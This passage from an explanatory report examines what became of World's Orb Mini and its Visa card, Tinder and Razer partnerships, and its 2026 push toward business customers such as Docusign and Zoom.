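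World could have given an update on the Orb Mini in April 2026, when it held another large event in San Francisco, called "Lift Off". Hoodline's *Stare Into Sam Altman's Eyeball Orb or Get Ghosted on Tinder* (2026) places Altman on stage there to promote new uses for World ID. WIRED's *Gazing Into Sam Altman’s Orb Now Proves You’re Human on Tinder* reported that the event brought no new hardware and no updates on existing hardware. World did say that month that it would bring its orb-on-demand service to San Francisco, and a pocket-sized model would suit a service that takes the scanner to the customer.

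The company also lost its head of device product some time before the June 2026 layoffs, according to Gizmodo's *Layoffs Reportedly Hit Sam Altman’s Creepy Eyeball-Scanning Startup* (2026), which cites Business Insider. The heads of several other departments left too, and a former employee partly blamed the company's culture and leadership. These departures don't show that the Mini was in trouble, but losing the head of device product is unlikely to have helped a device due that year.

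World may also have had less need for the Mini by then, since enrolment had slowed sharply after November 2025. A cheap portable scanner could still have helped by sparing people the trip to a shop. But World would have had to hand its most sensitive equipment to people it could not easily watch, at a time when its new customers were banks and employers who wanted stronger proof. With less than a month of 2026 left, World could still release the Mini on time, although nothing it had said in public suggested that it was about to.

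## What became of the Visa, Tinder and Razer partnerships?

The partnerships were meant to give people a reason to visit an Orb. Tinder and Razer each released something people could use, though neither has shown that many people wanted it. The Visa card does not seem to have reached any customers.

### The World Card

World planned to launch the card in the United States later in 2025 and was considering other countries, according to a World announcement in Thailand4's *World Unveils Game-Changing Tools* (2025). The card would connect directly to a user's World App wallet and work at the more than 150 million places that take Visa. CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin launches US identity platform* reported that only verified humans could have one. They would earn WLD when they paid for AI subscriptions, presumably including ChatGPT, from Altman's other company.

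Suppose someone in Austin has just received the launch grant of 16 WLD, worth about $16, and buys a $4 coffee. They tap the card, and the café's terminal sends a request through Visa's network to the company that issued the card. The issuer checks the wallet, takes about 4 WLD and approves the payment. The café receives $4, less its usual card fees, and handles no cryptocurrency. World said only that the customer spends WLD without converting it first and that the shop receives ordinary money. The other steps described here are based on how cards linked to crypto wallets generally work.

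Those steps are the difficult part. Users of World's wallet hold the private keys that move their tokens, so an issuer could not take 4 WLD at checkout on its own. The customer would have to authorise such withdrawals in advance or load a separate card balance. Whoever bore the risk that WLD lost value before the issuer sold it would probably charge for that. American tax rules also treated cryptocurrency as property, so every purchase made with WLD would count as the sale of an asset, on which the customer might owe tax.

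The card also needed an issuer, because Visa runs the payment network and generally leaves issuing cards to banks and other licensed firms. World named no issuer and gave no fees in its announcement, which suggests that the card was at an early stage.

World had said only that it "plans to launch" the Visa card, but some articles treated it as already live. PaymentsJournal's *iris scanning biometric verification goes live with exclusive visa card* said that people who enrolled would gain access to the card, and CardRates' *visa is betting on stablecoins as world id launches* said that users could already top one up with WLD.

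No evidence has emerged since then that anyone issued a World Card, in the United States or elsewhere. By October 2026 Tools for Humanity had renamed World App "World Money", and its App Store listing mentioned neither Visa nor a card. The listing may not have covered every feature, and it did describe a virtual bank account from which users could "spend", but a finance app would probably advertise a card that worked in 150 million places. World missed its 2025 date for the card and does not seem to have said publicly whether it still intends to issue it.

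Around the launch, World also announced deals with the payments company Stripe, Circle for its dollar-pegged token USDC, Kalshi for prediction markets and Morpho for crypto lending. These seem to have lasted better. The 2026 listing still named Stripe, Circle and Morpho as partners, though not Kalshi, and advertised a return of up to 15% a year on a user's first $1,000 of USDC through Morpho. Most of these deals put existing financial software into an app, which is easier than launching a payment card.

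### Tinder's human badge

Match Group, which owns Tinder, agreed to try World ID in Japan first. Global Dating Insights' *Tinder to Pilot Biometric ID Verification in Japan* described Japan as a market that has long valued safety and verification in online dating, and said it was unclear whether other regions would follow.

World presented the pilot as a check of both age and identity. An Orb cannot tell how old someone is, so the age check would have needed another source, such as the passport information that people could already store in World App. By April 2026 the publicity was about proving that users were human. It is unclear whether the age check ever reached users.

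To get the badge, a Tinder member has to enrol at an Orb and then link their World ID to their Tinder account. Tinder receives only a proof that a unique human holds the World ID, and other members see a badge on the profile. Mobile ID World's *World ID Verified-Human Badge Goes Global on Tinder* says the badge is optional and signals that a real, unique person is behind the account.

World announced the expansion on 17 April 2026 at its Lift Off event in San Francisco. Tinder members who verified would get five free boosts. According to WIRED's *Gazing Into Sam Altman’s Orb Now Proves You’re Human on Tinder*, a boost is normally a paid feature that shows a profile to up to ten times as many people for 30 minutes, so five would give two and a half hours of extra visibility. This is a better incentive than $16 in tokens because it is worth most to the people Tinder wants to verify. Scammers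 would also benefit from the boosts, but each one who enrolled would get only one badge.

Reports disagree about where the badge became available. WIRED wrote that Tinder users "around the globe" could now display it, and Mobile ID World also called the rollout global. But FeedBagel's *Tinder Partners with Sam Altman's World for Identity Verification via Physical Orbs* says it was available only in "select markets" including Japan and the United States, and Axios mentions only an expansion from Japan to the United States. The narrower version is probably right, because World had no obvious reason to understate its own launch, and FOX Business' *Tinder turns to eye scans to weed out bots* cites a World blog post saying that daters in the United States and Japan would "soon" be able to verify.

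### How the badge compares with Face Check

Tinder already had its own check, called Face Check, which needed no special hardware. A new member takes a short video selfie in the app, and the software tests whether a real person is physically present and whether the face matches the profile photos. Tinder said it had made Face Check compulsory for new users in seven countries and in California, and that more American states would follow.

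| | Face Check | World ID badge |
|---|---|---|
| What the member does | Takes a video selfie in Tinder | Visits an Orb and links a World ID |
| What it shows | A live person matches the profile photos | A unique human holds the linked World ID |
| Who must do it | New users in some markets | Nobody |
| What the member gets | Photo Verified badge | Human badge and five boosts |
| Reported effect | 60% less exposure to bad actors | None published, it seems |

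Face Check is more useful than World ID to someone deciding whether to meet a stranger. A World ID proof contains no face, so on its own it cannot show that the person in the photos is the person who enrolled. Face Check is meant to catch someone who visits an Orb, earns the badge and then fills their profile with pictures of a model.

World ID is better at detecting expelled members who try to come back. Tinder could look for returning faces among its own selfies, but faces are harder to tell apart than irises in a large database. But this advantage matters little while the badge is optional, because an expelled member can rejoin without one.

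Neither check shows what a person intends. FOX Business's warning signs for romance scams include "lovebombing", rushing to move the conversation off the app and asking for personal or financial information. A scammer whose face and irises are real can still do all of these things.

The lack of an optional badge is also very weak evidence that a profile is fake. Suppose 1,000 profiles include 50 fakes, and ten of the real members have a badge. A user who trusts only badges avoids all 50 fakes but also 940 real people. Among the profiles without a badge, 5.05% are fake, compared with 5% overall. The example probably overstates how common badges are. Even if all of World's roughly 1.1 million verified humans in North America lived in the United States, they would make up less than half a percent of American adults. Tinder users may be more willing than average to get verified, but the badge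 would need to become far more common before its absence looked suspicious. A compulsory check avoids this problem, at least for new accounts.

Match Group has reported that Face Check cut users' exposure to bad actors by 60%. AI CERTs' *World ID Lands on Tinder* says the company credits its earlier safety tools with reducing interactions with bad actors by more than 50%. These are the company's own numbers, and some of the bad actors may have moved to places or apps without the check. By contrast, WIRED's report on the expansion gave no results from World ID's Japanese pilot, and no figures for its effect on fraud or the number of members with a badge seem to have appeared since.

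### Razer's verified players

Razer (2025) announced its partnership with World on 17 March, more than six weeks before the San Francisco event, as "Razer ID verified by World ID". Razer makes gaming equipment, and a Razer ID is the single login for its software, payment service and rewards programme. The new version was available in 22 countries, including the United States. Americans could use it before World's official launch there because it also accepted a passport with a readable chip.

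A player signs in to Razer, chooses to verify and scans a QR code that opens World App. After an Orb scan or a document check, World App sends back a proof. Razer's *Proof of Human Verification FAQs* explains that the proof includes which of the two methods the player used but no personal data. Each World ID can verify only one Razer ID, so a player with two accounts has to choose which one to verify.

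The larger idea was that game developers would build on this login to offer modes for humans only. A verified player could still let a bot play a match, but a game that requires everyone to verify can make its bans last.

The first game due to use the login was Tokyo Beast, a Japanese title in which players could collect NFTs, tradable digital items recorded on a blockchain. It was the only game Razer had announced, according to Blockworks' *Razer and Sam Altman’s World add ID verification to video games*. The game opened on 9 June 2025 and closed on 24 August. BlockchainGamer.biz's *TOKYO BEAST shuts down after 76 days* (2025) reported that the game's producer blamed high operating costs. No sign points to the World ID login as a cause, and it is unclear whether the game ever used it. No second game seems to have replaced Tokyo Beast.

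Razer justified the project with a survey commissioned by Tools for Humanity, in which 59% of gamers said they regularly met unauthorised bots and 18% said bots had made them give up a game entirely. The headline figure was that 87% of American gamers wanted to know whether they were playing against bots, but Razer reported further down that a smaller share, nearly three in five, thought it important to know. Bots do annoy players, but wanting to avoid them is weak evidence that people will have their irises photographed.

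The login was still available in early December 2026, when Razer's *Proof of Human* page offered the human badge. Razer also said there that verification was "now available at select RazerStores", so the plan to put World's verification in its shops seems to have gone ahead at least in part, though Razer did not name the shops. World and Razer had also planned "League of Humans" tournaments for verified players. There appears to be no evidence that any took place, and Razer's page did not mention them.

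Razer's rewards give some indication of how many people took part. In 2025 it gave points to the first 10,000 users who verified. A later offer, starting on 1 December 2025, included 10,000 vouchers for $10 off a purchase of $99 or more. Razer extended the offer and was still advertising vouchers a year later. Unless it had added more, fewer than 10,000 people had used one by then. The number who verified could be higher, since many people may not have wanted to spend $99.

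World pays Razer a fee for users who verify through Razer, although Blania's business model depends on platforms paying World. Paying a partner to bring in the first users can make sense for a young network, and World was already rewarding users directly with crypto and, by 2026, trial subscriptions to Netflix and Apple TV. But because World pays Razer, the partnership does not show that a games company would pay for proof of human. In its terms, Razer does not guarantee that World's verification is accurate, and it tells players that they use World at their own risk.

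### The turn to business customers

World used Lift Off to promote itself to companies as well as to daters. Axios reported that Docusign, which handles electronic signatures, was testing World ID and that Zoom planned to use it against deepfakes on video calls. Okta, which manages company logins, and Vercel, which hosts websites, were working with World on ways to confirm that a person had approved an AI system's action. Sada, the product chief, told WIRED that he hoped to work with social media companies next and was encouraged that Reddit had begun testing World ID.

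A contract usually needs to show who signed it, and World ID does not supply a name. It can still help if Docusign links a customer's account to their World ID in advance, because a thief who later steals the password would also need a proof from the same World ID. Docusign or the customer's employer would establish who the person is, and World ID would show that the same person has returned.

The same limit applies to Zoom. Nusca's newsletter said in October that the blue badge signals that people on a call are human and "are the person who they claim to be". World's face check can tie the person on screen to an Orb enrolment, but it can't confirm that someone who joins as "Chief Financial Officer" holds that job. That requires another check, such as a company login.

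Employers also have less use for the Orb's main advantage. A bank doesn't need an iris database to stop someone from joining the payroll twice, because it already knows how many people it employs. It needs to confirm that the person asking for a transfer is the colleague they appear to be, which it could do by enrolling its own staff's faces. World has more to offer when employees of two firms meet and neither firm has records of the other's staff.

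Zoom's progress is hard to follow from the announcements. WIRED wrote in April that Zoom users could "now" require others to verify before joining a call, while Axios wrote on the day of the event that Zoom "plans" to add the feature. In October, World announced again that Zoom was adopting its technology. This may have been a different product, or the first may have taken six months to arrive.

VanEck was trying out an office Orb in the spring, and in October World named it as an adopter alongside Bain Capital, another investment firm. World launched its tools for banks that same month, but the newsletter's item, headlined "Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'", named no bank as a customer. Companies can reserve the check for sensitive calls, so most employees at a firm that adopts World ID might rarely use it.

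One of the Lift Off partnerships did not exist. Tools for Humanity said that World's new Concert Kit, which lets musicians set aside tickets for verified humans, would first appear on Bruno Mars's world tour. Spokespeople for Mars and the concert promoter Live Nation denied this, and Tools for Humanity confirmed that there was no partnership. By 22 April, five days after the event, the company had replaced Mars in its publicity with the band Thirty Seconds to Mars. The similar names suggest a mix-up, though WIRED's correction did not explain what happened.

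Whatever the cause, World had presented a famous musician as a partner without an agreement. That is a good reason to check whether the other company has confirmed a partnership, and then whether its customers can use the product. Razer's login meets both criteria, although World pays for the referrals. The World Card has Visa's name on it but still has no known issuer or cardholder.
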